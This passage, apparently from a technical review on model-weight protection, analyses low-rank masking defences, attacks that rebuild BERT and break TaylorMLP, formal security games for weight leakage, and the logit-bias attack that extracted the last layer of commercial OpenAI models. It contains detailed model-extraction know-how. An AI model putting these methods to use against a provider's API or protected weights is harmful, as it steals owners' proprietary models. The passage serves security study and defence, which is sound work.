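An obvious repair is to use several mask directions instead of one and give each column its own mixture of them. Xiong, Sun and colleagues proposed a defence built on low-rank masks in *LoRO*. Zhou and colleagues note that a mask of rank r still leaves d − r directions of each column exposed. Their attack, Collapse, exploits this by combining views from several key refreshes.

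Liu and colleagues tried the repair on BERT with SST-2, where the masks lie in a space of 768 dimensions. Removing r mask directions leaves the attacker with a projection of W that has 768 − r rows and an unknown scale on each column. The experiment therefore shows how well someone with the right public checkpoint can rebuild a model from projections of different sizes.

| Mask rank | Directions left to the attacker | Columns matched correctly | Agreement with the original | TEE arithmetic, relative to running the protected matrices inside it |
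|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 767 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 704 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 640 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 512 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 256 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker did not need to know the rank in advance, because the singular values drop sharply where the mask ends. The attack identified the correct rank from this drop every time.

Even with two thirds of the directions removed, the attacker could still tell almost every column apart, because the columns are nearly at right angles to one another and a third of a column is enough to recognise it. Rebuilding a working model requires much more. SST-2 has two possible answers in roughly equal numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer would agree with the original about half the time. On a test set of 872 sentences, 48.05 per cent agreement is indistinguishable from guessing. The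 74.43 per cent agreement at rank 256 is only about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

The agreement figures also depend on how the attack fills in the directions it has removed. Liu and colleagues write that the rebuilt weights keep the private changes from fine-tuning because the attack starts from the host's columns and not the public ones, but this holds only for directions outside the mask. Along the mask directions, the least-squares fit can subtract any amount, and the best fit always makes the rebuilt column agree exactly with the public one. If u is a removed direction, c is the host's column, g is its public partner, p is the fitted scale and b is the fitted amount of mask along u, the fit sets b = u·c − p(u·g). The rebuilt column's component along u is then (u·c − b)/p = u·g.

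So the rebuilt model combines private weights in the visible directions with public weights in the rest, and at rank 512 most of it comes from the public weights.

This makes the collapse in agreement rather surprising. Wang and colleagues measured a distance of only about 0.044 between a BERT column and its public original, both scaled to length one. Filling in the missing directions from the checkpoint should then leave an error of at most 4 or 5 per cent of a column's length, if the attack gets the scales and mask directions right. Talaria's client, which has no checkpoint, would have a relative error of 94 per cent with 512 rows out of 4,096, so the rebuilt BERT is very close to the original by comparison, even though it is useless.

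One explanation is that the small changes from fine-tuning contain nearly all the information the model has about the task, and a third of them is not enough. Liu and colleagues favour a similar explanation, saying that the attack cannot recover the part of the private weights that lies within the mask directions, and that this part grows with the rank. Alternatively, small errors in estimating 512 mask directions may add up over BERT's 12 blocks of layers. Rebuilding the model with the true mask directions would distinguish between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report that test.

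They also don't report how well the public checkpoint does alone. Public BERT has no output layer for sentiment, so it can't classify sentiment until someone adds one. With the original's last layer attached, it would be the same as the hybrid with a mask covering all 768 directions. The hybrid is already at chance at rank 512, so I'd guess the public checkpoint would be too. If so, the high agreement at low ranks comes from recovered private weights and not from what the two models had in common.

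An observer may be able to get more from a projection than the table shows. The attacker in these tests made no queries. ArrowMatch and Collapse both finish by training on a little labelled data, and a host could do the same starting from the hybrid. The mask directions are combinations of the matrix's own columns, so they tend to include the directions in which the matrix is largest. A random projection with the same number of rows would probably preserve more of what matters.

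As the table shows, a rank-512 mask protects the weights, but the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. At rank 64, the TEE does an eighth of that work, but the rebuilt model scored 90.37 per cent on SST-2, close enough to the original's 91.63 to be useful to most thieves.

### Models without a public ancestor

All of this evidence concerns models that started as a public checkpoint. The attack failed completely when Liu and colleagues ran ArrowRevelio on their GPT-2 classifier with the wrong checkpoint, one that had the same architecture but was trained separately. ArrowRevelio matched 0.09 per cent of columns, compared with about 0.06 per cent expected from random pairing, and the rebuilt model's accuracy was 51.83 per cent.

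The correct GPT-2 checkpoint had a matching score of 0.80, compared with 0.009 for the wrong one, so an attacker such as a host could identify the right checkpoint by trying every public model of the right shape. This won't work if none of them is the ancestor.

Low-rank masks can hide a matrix very well from an observer who knows nothing about it. *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication* (Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson, 2026) studies them in arithmetic that wraps around, as in LWE. If the user adds a suitable random mask of rank 10 to a matrix of random zeros and ones, even an attacker with unlimited computing power can guess any given entry correctly less than 50.05 per cent of the time. Unlike ArrowCloak's mask, a mask in this arithmetic also has no size that an attacker could use to find it.

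The same analysis shows that the mask's protection depends on what the observer already knows. The observer knows that the original differs from the masked matrix by a matrix of rank r or less, which rules out most candidates for the original. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for masks drawn uniformly, the remaining candidates keep the relative odds they had before the observer saw the masked matrix. If the observer's earlier knowledge leaves only one of them possible, the mask hides nothing. A public checkpoint comes close to narrowing the candidates to one.

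A company that trains its own model from scratch is therefore in a much better position than the owners in these experiments. Wang and colleagues agree, and add that even the older scaling and shuffling schemes may be good enough in that case. I think this underestimates what the host can see. A host needs only the masked weights to find and remove ArrowCloak's mask, so it could do this to any model. It would then have nearly all of each column, in an unknown order and at an unknown scale. Nobody in this exchange tested whether that is enough to rebuild a model that has no public ancestor.

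## The case that the answer depends on what counts as a leak

With a rank-512 mask, the rebuilt BERT weights should have been within about 5 per cent of the originals, but the model did no better than guessing. If weights follow a bell curve, rounding them to the best 16 evenly spaced values changes them more, by about 11 per cent, yet a large model with 4-bit weights works almost as well as the original. Two people can therefore agree on what an observer has and still disagree about whether the weights have leaked, if one judges by how close the values are and the other by whether the model works.

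Yang and colleagues tried to define a leak using a method from cryptography. They described each kind of leak as a game between an owner and an attacker. A release is secure against that leak if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage in the game.

### Three games

In every game, the owner trains a model with weights W and computes a view V = Release(sk, W), where sk is a secret key if the scheme has one. The attacker receives V and any public information pk, such as the projection matrix M.

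In the weight recovery game, the attacker guesses W* for the true weights W and wins if Dist(W*, W) ≤ δ, where Dist is a measure of distance and δ is a tolerance. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning.

The efficient inference game is for releases that let the recipient run the model, but only slowly. The attacker also receives a random input x and returns an answer y*. The attacker wins if Dist(y*, y′) ≤ δ, where y′ is the slow model's answer to x, and if producing y* took less computation than running the slow model.

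The indistinguishability game uses two different sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, trained on the same data. The owner picks one at random and releases V = Release(sk, W_b), where b is 0 or 1. The attacker sees W₀, W₁ and V and guesses b. The attacker's advantage is 2|Pr(correct) − ½|, which is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right.

Yang and colleagues prove that a release is secure in the weight recovery game if it is secure in either the efficient inference game or the indistinguishability game. Security in the efficient inference game is enough because an attacker who recovered W could run it at full speed. To see why security in the indistinguishability game is enough, suppose an attacker recovers W a tenth of the time and otherwise gets a matrix that matches neither candidate. The attacker can answer "W₀" if the recovered matrix matches W₀ and "W₁" otherwise.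 This answer is right a tenth of the time when the owner released W₀ and always right when the owner released W₁. The attacker is therefore right 55 per cent of the time overall, an advantage of 0.1, which equals the chance of recovering W.

They also suggest, but don't prove, that suitable limits on computation would make indistinguishability stronger than efficient inference. Security against weight recovery is the weakest of the three properties. Yang and colleagues consider it too weak to describe real-world security and use it mainly to show that a scheme is broken.

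What counts as recovery depends heavily on the tolerance δ. Yang and colleagues give 0.001 as an example, which would exclude a working 4-bit copy. A tolerance of 5 per cent would still exclude the 4-bit copy but would probably include the useless BERT model.

### How TaylorMLP fails

Yang and colleagues tested their definitions on TaylorMLP, which Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Taylor Unswift*. TaylorMLP is meant to let a developer release a model for people to run on their own machines, without giving up ownership or enabling abuse. It replaces the weights in the feed-forward layers with the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a curve near a chosen point by a sum of powers. This version typically runs up to eight times slower than the original, so a developer could give it away and reserve the fast one for authorised users.

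In a feed-forward layer, the model applies a curved function Act to a number and multiplies the result by a weight w. TaylorMLP expands Act around a point s and publishes the coefficients

w × Act⁽ⁿ⁾(s) / n!

for n = 1, 2 and so on, where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative. The recipient knows Act but not w or s.

The attack divides one coefficient by another, which cancels w. Suppose Act(x) = x³, w = 5 and s = 2. The first derivative is 3s² = 12 and the second is 6s = 12, so the owner publishes 5 × 12 = 60 and 5 × 12 / 2 = 30. The attacker multiplies the second number by 2! to get 60, then divides the first by it to get 1. This ratio equals 3s²/6s = s/2, so s = 2 and w = 60/12 = 5. Real activation functions need a numerical solver, but the method is the same. Many weights also share each s, so the attacker has far more equations than unknowns.

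Yang and colleagues ran the attack on six models, from OPT-125M to Llama-2-13B, and recovered between 99.76 and 100 per cent of the protected weights to within 1 per cent of their true values. For Llama-2-13B, they recovered 2.8 billion weights in under ten minutes on an ordinary 20-core machine with no GPU, at an estimated cost of $0.22. The attack missed a few weights because of rounding errors in the ratios.

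They conclude that TaylorMLP fails all three tests. They are right about weight recovery and indistinguishability, but their argument about efficient inference assumes that recovering the weights and running them once takes much less time than running the slow model once. That assumption fails for a short prompt when the attack takes 571 seconds. If the slow model needs eight seconds for an answer and the original needs one, the attack saves time overall only if the attacker wants at least 82 answers. That is still a terrible result for the owner, and a version of the game with many inputs would capture this.

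### A projection in the same games

The efficient inference game does not apply to a projection MW, because nobody can run the model from a projection alone.

In the weight recovery game, an attacker with no prior knowledge does badly against a projection. With 512 rows out of 4,096, the minimum-norm guess is far outside any sensible tolerance. But this is not very reassuring, because an attacker who knew half the rows of W exactly would still lose.

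If M is public, the attacker can win the indistinguishability game by computing MW₀ and MW₁ and checking which one equals V. This fails only if M(W₀ − W₁) = 0, because both candidates then have the same projection. In the earlier example, the columns (2, −1, 3) and (3, 0, 2) both gave (5, 2), so no attacker could tell them apart. The column (2, −1, 4) gives (6, 3), so an attacker could distinguish it from both. For two separately trained models and a random M, a single row of M is almost certainly enough to tell the models apart.

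The same attack works on any release that the attacker can recompute from the weights, including a rounded copy, a low-rank approximation or a fingerprint. To resist this attack, an informative release needs a secret key or some randomness, such as the noise in differential privacy.

How much this failure matters depends on whether the observer has candidate weights to test. Someone who buys a file of supposedly stolen weights could use a published projection to check that they are genuine. A competitor could check whether a model that a company claims as its own is an unmodified public one. An observer with no candidates can't use the attack. A verifier's purpose, however, is to tell models apart, so a view that lets anyone check which weights a developer used cannot also pass the indistinguishability test.

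Neither game covers an observer who ends up with different weights that do the same job. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals for someone who copies a model. Accuracy means that the copy performs as well as the original on some kind of task, and fidelity means that it gives the same outputs on every input. A copy can meet either goal without having the original weights.

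### Copies that work without the exact weights

The best evidence about working copies comes from compression research. Compression can also produce a projection, but in that case the owner chooses M after looking at W.

A random M keeps on average m/d of the matrix's squared norm, the sum of its squared entries. Truncating the singular value decomposition to rank m keeps the sum of the squares of the m largest singular values. By the Eckart–Young theorem, which *AA-SVD* (2026) takes as its starting point, no other matrix of rank m is closer to the original. If a four-by-four matrix has singular values 8, 4, 2 and 1, its squared norm is 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85. A random M with two rows keeps half of that on average, while the rank-two truncation keeps 64 + 16 = 80, or 94 per cent.

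The truncation is a projection whose M has the m leading directions of W as rows. The owner has to reveal M along with MW for the copy to work, so the rank-m copy takes about twice as many numbers as a random projection with m rows, where M contains no information about W. In the example, a rank-one truncation would be the fairer comparison, and it still keeps 75 per cent.

Real weight matrices also have much of their norm in the leading directions. *VeFA* (2025) reports that about two thirds of the directions hold more than 99 per cent of the squared norm in GPT-2 Medium, the language model RoBERTa-base and the image model CLIP ViT-B/16. A random projection with the same number of rows would keep 67 per cent. But storing a square matrix as two factors saves space only if they keep fewer than half of the directions, so making a model smaller this way requires discarding many more of them.

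An observer can have most of the squared norm of the changes made by training and still not have a working model. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) describes an experiment that truncated these changes in the weight matrices of small networks. At rank 50, the truncated changes kept about 88 per cent of their squared norm, but the networks performed at chance. They started to recover only at a rank of 80 to 100, and the baseline networks were 128 numbers wide. This fits the explanation that the rebuilt BERT failed because it had only part of a small but important change.

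Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* that the size of a change to the weights is a poor guide to how much it matters. Many recent methods therefore try to preserve the layer's output on sample text. They minimise the error in XW, where the rows of X are inputs the layer receives, rather than the error in W. Compression can then remove a direction that real inputs never use without increasing this error, however large the weights along it. Thoma and colleagues also take into account how strongly each output affects the model's predictions, which improved perplexity by 19 per cent on average over earlier methods. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5.5 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens.

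Bini, Christensen and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression*. They leave the trained weights unchanged and train only the choice of which directions to remove, so that the compressed model's predictions stay as close as possible to the original's. The table compares their results on Llama-2-7B with those of SVD-LLM, which minimises the output error one layer at a time. Accuracy is averaged over six tests of common sense, science and mathematics, on which random guessing would score about 32.5 per cent.

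| Parameters removed | Perplexity, layer by layer | Perplexity, learned directions | Accuracy, layer by layer | Accuracy, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| 30% | 10.4 | 6.6 | 46.0% | 52.9% |
| 50% | 30.2 | 8.0 | 36.8% | 47.8% |
| 70% | 214.9 | 10.9 | 32.2% | 42.2% |

With 70 per cent of the parameters removed, the layer-by-layer copy does no better than chance, while the copy with learned directions keeps about 40 per cent of the original's margin over chance. Nearly all of the difference came from choosing the directions well. Bini and colleagues' own model had the same ranks before training, but its perplexity was 222.8.

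These copies are exact projections of the original weights, so a recipient has the products of W with a known set of vectors and no information about the remaining directions. At 70 per cent compression, the query, key and value matrices keep about one direction in seven, close to the one in eight that Talaria's client would get with 512 rows out of 4,096. Huang and colleagues' null-space argument also applies, since infinitely many original models fit the compressed one. The exact weights therefore stay secret, but the recipient still has a mediocre working model.

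This does not mean Talaria's client could do the same, because choosing the directions well requires the full model, and a client with a random sketch cannot choose them at all. Even plain truncation, which keeps as much of the norm as possible, severely degrades language models, so the minimum-norm guess from a random sketch would almost certainly be useless.

More recent models are not much easier to compress in this way. *AA-SVD* reports average accuracy on seven tests, where guessing would score about 31 per cent. Removing a fifth of the parameters lowered Llama-3-8B from 60 to 50 per cent and Qwen-2.5-7B from 60 to 53. Removing two fifths lowered them to 41 and 44. Bini and colleagues removed a fifth of Qwen3-4B's parameters with a smaller loss, from 61.3 to 57.2 per cent on their six tests. A low-rank copy is therefore a real leak, but its recipient gets a noticeably worse model.

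### Four-bit copies are nearly as good as the original

Quantization preserves much more. NVFP4, a widely used format, stores each weight in four bits and gives every group of 16 weights a shared 8-bit scale, so it takes about 4.5 bits per weight instead of 16. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports that average benchmark scores fell by 0.6 points for the 375-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter one.

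Even this overstates the damage to the weights. NVFP4 can also round the intermediate results that pass between layers, which makes the model faster on recent hardware. In a separate comparison on three benchmarks, the 375-billion-parameter model lost 0.74 points when both the weights and the intermediate results were rounded. The loss disappeared when only the weights were cut to 4 bits and the intermediate results kept 8 or 16. An observer who received the 4-bit weights could avoid the loss by running them this way, though the model would be slower.

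Smaller models lose more accuracy. With a different 4-bit format, the K2-Horizon models with 7, 3.7 and 0.9 billion parameters lost 2.1, 6.9 and 5.3 points. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) also reports that very large models keep decent accuracy, while small ones often lose a non-negligible amount. The format also matters. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports that another 4-bit format trailed NVFP4 by 10 per cent on average, and that two simple fixes cut the gap to less than 1 per cent. The K2-Horizon tests used short inputs, so they don't show how well the 4-bit models handle long documents.

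Counting bits would be a very misleading way to measure these leaks. A random sketch with 512 of 4,096 rows, stored in 16 bits, takes 2 bits per original weight and is useless as a model. Llama-2-7B with 70 per cent of its parameters removed takes 4.8 bits per original weight and performs quite badly. An NVFP4 copy takes slightly less than 4.8 bits per weight and can do nearly everything the original can. The comparison is rough because these are different models, but the differences in performance are far too large for that to explain.

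An owner who wants to stop other people from using a large model should therefore treat a 4-bit copy as the model itself. The copy would still not count as a leak under the weight recovery test at a strict tolerance, because a huge number of different originals round to the same copy.

### Recovering the last layer up to a symmetry

An attacker can learn the last layer of a language model almost exactly, up to a change of coordinates, and still not have a model they can run.

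The last layer multiplies the model's final hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W with h rows and one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than h. LLaMA-65B, for instance, has 32,000 tokens and an h of 8,192, so its last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the model.

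Carlini and colleagues recovered this layer for two commercial models using only outputs available to paying customers. If an attacker sends n prompts and stacks the resulting logits as rows of a table Q, then Q = HW, where each row of H is the hidden state for one prompt. Q resembles a projection of W, but the attacker doesn't know H and can make n larger than h.

The rank of Q cannot exceed h, however many prompts the attacker sends. For example, if h = 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and W has rows (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), then the hidden states (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, 3) give the logits (1, 1, 3), (2, 0, 4) and (1, 3, 5). The third list is three times the first minus the second, so it does not increase the rank, and the attacker concludes that h is 2. In practice, the attacker runs a singular value decomposition on Q and looks for where the singular values drop sharply to near zero.

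The decomposition also reveals the layer itself, up to an unknown invertible h × h matrix S. In the example, the attacker could use the first two lists of logits, (1, 1, 3) and (2, 0, 4), as the rows of the recovered layer. This layer equals SW, where S has rows (1, 1) and (2, 0). Its entries differ from those of W, but it gives the same logits when each hidden state g is replaced with gS⁻¹, because (gS⁻¹)(SW) = gW.

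OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, not logits, and let users add a bias to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four chosen tokens at a time into the top five alongside a fixed reference token, then calculated each token's score relative to the reference. Repeating this across the vocabulary gave them complete lists of logits.

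"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports that the hidden dimension, h, was 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage, and OpenAI confirmed both numbers. Extracting the full last layers cost $4 and $12. After the best choice of the linear transformation S, the typical error was at most 0.0007 per weight, compared with about 0.02 for a random guess in the researchers' tests on open models. The researchers found h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request. They did not extract those models' last layers, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

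Whether recovering SW counts as recovering the weights depends on how Dist is defined. The attack fails if Dist compares matrices entry by entry, because SW can be very far from W, but it succeeds if Dist first allows for the best choice of S. The second definition is fairer when W and SW can be part of equivalent models, but not every S meets that condition.

Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer. The possible hidden states then lie on a sphere, and multiplying them by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. For example, if W triples the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged, a circle of radius one becomes an ellipse six units long and two units wide. An attacker who fits the ellipse to enough outputs learns how W stretches space, but not how the circle was rotated beforehand, because rotating the circle first produces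 the same ellipse. Fitting the ellipsoid therefore narrows the unknown S from any invertible matrix to a rotation or reflection.

Carlini and colleagues tried this refinement on a model with 14 million parameters. It is much harder for large models, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, because the number of outputs required grows with h² instead of h. OpenAI's small babbage-002 model would require about 1.2 million outputs, which would have cost $1,056 at September 2025 prices. Carlini and colleagues had estimated $12 for finding the same layer up to an invertible matrix. At GPT-4 Turbo's prices, the outputs for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost more than $16 million. Fitting the ellipsoid then takes time proportional to h⁶, so doubling h makes it 64 times slower. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate that their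 method would take thousands of years on a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn that this is only a rough guide.

The ellipsoid also allows a version of the indistinguishability attack. Anyone who knows a model's last layer can check whether a list of log-probabilities lies on the model's ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues tried this with four open models, and each output was closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it. The check also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from a version saved slightly earlier in training. One complete output is enough to identify the model, though it is far from enough to reveal the weights.

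Even unlimited queries would leave the output matrix W ambiguous up to a rotation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains that if O is a rotation, replacing the final hidden state g with gO⁻¹ and W with OW leaves every logit unchanged for every prompt, so the outputs contain no information about O. Carlini and colleagues had already shown how to adjust a transformer's other layers to match, which gives a functionally identical model with different weights. If only recovering the exact W counts as a leak, then stealing this second model would not count, even though the thief could use it exactly like the original.

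Khilar also looked at what an attacker could learn about the layer below. In a toy model with h = 64, the inputs to that layer used only 8 of the 64 directions. Changing how the first weight matrix treats the other 56 did not change any output, which left 1,792 of its 2,048 weights free to vary. Khilar argues that this is why nobody has extended the attack past the last layer. This is a good explanation of why exact recovery is impossible, but it does little to show that an attacker couldn't build a working copy, since the attacker could set all 1,792 weights to zero without affecting the output. Real models may also use many more of their directions than this one does.

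After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. By late 2025, according to Finlayson and colleagues, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models through awkward workarounds. Rounding the weights is no defence, since Carlini and colleagues found the hidden size of a 4-bit LLaMA-7B as easily as the 16-bit original's. Adding noise to the logits protects the weights better than it protects the hidden size. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still found the correct hidden size when the noise was as large as the logits themselves.

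Removing log-probabilities does not hide the logits if users can still bias individual tokens. An attacker can adjust the biases until a different token scores highest, then use the size of the adjustment to work out the difference between the two tokens' logits. Carlini and colleagues' most efficient version of this attack needed an average of 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

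## Whether known structure in the weights fills in what a projection leaves out

Huang and colleagues' secrecy proof for Talaria assumes that the observer knows nothing about W except the sketch. The proof could fail if the observer also knows that W is low-rank, sparse, quantized or related to a public checkpoint. Each of these facts rules out most of the infinitely many matrices that fit the projection, but the observer recovers the weights only if a single candidate remains and a computer can find it.

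### Low-rank matrices

Suppose the observer knows that W has rank r ≤ m. Then W = AB, where A has d rows and r columns and B has r rows and d columns, and the sketch is MW = (MA)B. If M is random, MA almost certainly has rank r, so the rows of MW span the same space as the rows of B. The observer therefore learns B, up to a change of coordinates. But the sketch constrains A only through MA, which leaves each of A's r columns undetermined in d − m dimensions.

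Knowing the rank r leaves (d − m)r free dimensions. For d = 4,096, m = 512 and r = 16, that is 57,344, compared with 14,680,064 for an observer who doesn't know the rank.

Suppose W is the rank-one matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and M is (1, 1), so the sketch is (3, 6). An observer who knows that W has rank one can work out that each row is a multiple of (1, 2) and that the two multipliers add up to 3, but not whether they are 1 and 2 or, say, 5 and −2.

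Counting equations would be misleading here because most of them repeat information about B that the others already provide. The sketch contains 2,097,152 numbers and a rank-16 matrix has fewer than 131,072 independent ones, so there are about 16 equations for every unknown.

A two-sided sketch supplies the missing information about A. The owner also releases WN, where N is a known matrix with d rows and only a few columns. The observer then has

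WN = A(BN)

MW = (MA)B

and can multiply either one by the other known matrix to get MWN = (MA)(BN). If MWN has rank r, then MA has independent columns and BN has independent rows. The pseudoinverse, written ⁺, inverts a matrix as far as possible. Here (MA)⁺(MA) and (BN)(BN)⁺ are both the r × r identity matrix, and (MWN)⁺ = (BN)⁺(MA)⁺. Therefore

(WN)(MWN)⁺(MW) = A(BN)(BN)⁺(MA)⁺(MA)B = AB = W

In the example, let N be the column (1, 1). Then WN is the column (3, 6) and MWN is 9. Multiplying the column (3, 6) by the row (3, 6) and dividing by 9 gives the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are the rows of W.

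For a rank-16 matrix, M needs only 16 rows and N only 16 columns. That is 131,072 numbers in total, which determine the whole matrix, while a one-sided sketch 16 times larger does not. The formula also works if M and N pick out some of W's rows and columns. *Generalized Inverses of Matrix Products* (2026) credits Hamm and Huang with proving that recovery is then exact if and only if the entries where those rows and columns cross form a matrix with the same rank as W, and treats this as a special case of a more general formula.

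Tropp, Yurtsever and colleagues (2016), in *Practical sketching algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation*, reach the same conclusion about the two halves, writing that "both parts are necessary". Their method is a more careful version of the formula:

1. Find a set of perpendicular unit vectors Q that spans the columns of WN.
2. Solve (MQ)X = MW for X by least squares.
3. Return QX.

A proven bound on the average error is zero for a matrix of exact rank r if N has at least r + 2 columns and M has at least two more rows than N has columns. For rank 16, N needs at least 18 columns and M at least 20 rows. The extra rows and columns also help with rounding errors. *Fast and stable randomized low-rank matrix approximation* (2020) warns that MWN is almost always ill-conditioned, so small errors in the sketch can become large when the observer inverts MWN.

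Talaria releases only MW, and the system by Zhang and Wang releases only the right-hand half. An owner who outsources training could easily release both, because training multiplies by W from one side to compute a layer's outputs and from the other to calculate how to correct them.

### How close trained weights are to low rank

If W is only approximately low-rank, the error depends on how much of it lies outside the leading directions. Tropp and colleagues show that if N has 2r + 1 columns and M has 4r + 3 rows, the average squared error is at most four times that of the best rank-r approximation. But for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a sketch of this size has as many numbers as the matrix when r is 682, a sixth of the full rank, so the guarantee is useful only if a small fraction of the directions holds nearly everything that matters.

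Ordinary training does not produce such matrices. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) trained language models with up to 500 million parameters and compressed them by truncating their singular values. With standard training, they could make the largest model only 1.14 times smaller before its loss on held-out text rose by 4 per cent. For a square matrix, this means keeping about 44 per cent of the directions.

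They also tried a training method that subtracts a small amount from every singular value at each step, which shrinks the small ones proportionally more. This let them compress the same model by a factor of 1.89 for the same increase in loss. Owners who train this way to save memory therefore make their weights easier to recover, but an observer would still need more than half as many numbers as there are weights. A two-sided sketch can't recover a low-rank copy from fewer numbers than the copy contains.

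Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular values of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with those expected of a matrix of independent random numbers. In all three models, the query matrices had some singular values far above the random range, while those of the attention-output matrices stayed close to it. An observer might be able to estimate the few large directions of a query matrix from a sketch, but an attention-output matrix has much less of this structure to estimate.

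The large directions are not enough for a working copy either. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from its matrices before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards caused a sharp drop. The BERT model rebuilt from a rank-512 mask may have failed for a similar reason. An observer who recovers only the large directions of a fine-tuned model could miss what the owner's fine-tuning added.

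### Subtracting a public checkpoint

Suppose instead that the private model started from a public checkpoint with weights W₀. The observer computes MW₀ and subtracts it from MW, which leaves M(W − W₀), a sketch of the changes made by fine-tuning. ArrowRevelio had to undo a mask and a shuffle before it could use the checkpoint, but a plain projection has neither.

In the three-weight example, the private column was (2, −1, 3) and its sketch was (5, 2). If the public column is (2, −1, 2.9), its sketch is (4.9, 1.9). The two sketches differ by (0.1, 0.1), and the change in the weights that produces this difference with the smallest sum of squares is about (0.03, 0.03, 0.07). Adding this change to the public column gives an estimate that is off by about 0.03 in each entry, compared with 0.67 without the checkpoint.

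Most of the improvement, though, comes from the checkpoint, which anyone can download. A fine-tuned BERT column differs from its public original by about 4.4 per cent of its length. A random sketch with one row for every eight weights reveals an eighth of the squared change, which reduces the error to about 4.1 per cent. The observer's estimate is then close to W in distance, but the observer has learned very little that was private.

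The gap between a public checkpoint and the private weights can be even smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning moved no weight in a model by as much as 1 per cent of the original weights' standard deviation. An observer with the public checkpoint therefore knows every private weight to within 1 per cent of that standard deviation before receiving any sketch. How much of the change the sketch reveals depends on whether the change has any structure.

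The change from the checkpoint has low rank by design if the owner used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) notes that the sum can still have full rank, so the observer may find no low-rank structure in W itself. But the observer can subtract the checkpoint's contribution from both halves of a two-sided sketch and then use the recovery formula on the change. With rank-16 LoRA, 20 rows and 18 columns are enough to recover the private matrix exactly. A one-sided sketch with 512 rows still leaves 57,344 free dimensions per matrix.

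The observer may not need the original checkpoint. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) note in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that if two models are fine-tuned from the same original using LoRA of ranks r₁ and r₂, their difference has rank at most r₁ + r₂. An observer who has one of them in full can subtract its sketch from a sketch of the other.

LoRA may also leave some matrices unchanged. In the *What Broke & Why* experiments, the embedding and output layers stayed identical to the public ones, so an observer would know them without any sketch.

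Rounding makes the rest harder to recover. Owners often merge the LoRA change into the weights and store the result in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with rounding errors of up to 0.4 per cent of each weight. The LoRA run in *What Broke & Why* moved the weights about seven times less than full fine-tuning did, so the total change was below about 0.15 per cent of the weights' size. The rounding errors could be as large as the change, and they don't have low rank. A small two-sided sketch might therefore recover the change poorly, but it would work well if the owner computed the sketch before rounding.

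Full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, usually produces changes with much higher rank:

- *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues, who found that explaining 90 per cent of the variance in the change takes 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter. If that adapter has rank 16, the change needs a rank of 160 to 1,600.
- *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B with their originals. Apart from Gemma's token embedding, the changes had full rank or close to it. Exact rank is a harsh test, since rounding alone can give a matrix full rank.
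- *Behemoth* (2026) has a counterexample. After full fine-tuning on a single edited fact, fewer than 40 of 256 directions held 95 per cent of the change, but this was a small model trained on synthetic data.

At the low end of the first range, with r = 160, Tropp and colleagues' design needs 321 columns and 643 rows. Its average squared error is at most four times the missing 10 per cent, so on average it recovers at least 60 per cent of the squared change. A one-sided sketch with the same total of 964 rows would recover about 24 per cent. Sixty per cent may be too little for a working copy, since the small networks in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* performed no better than chance with 88 per cent. At the high end, with r = 1,600, the sketch would need more numbers than the matrix contains.

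### Sparse weights and sparse changes

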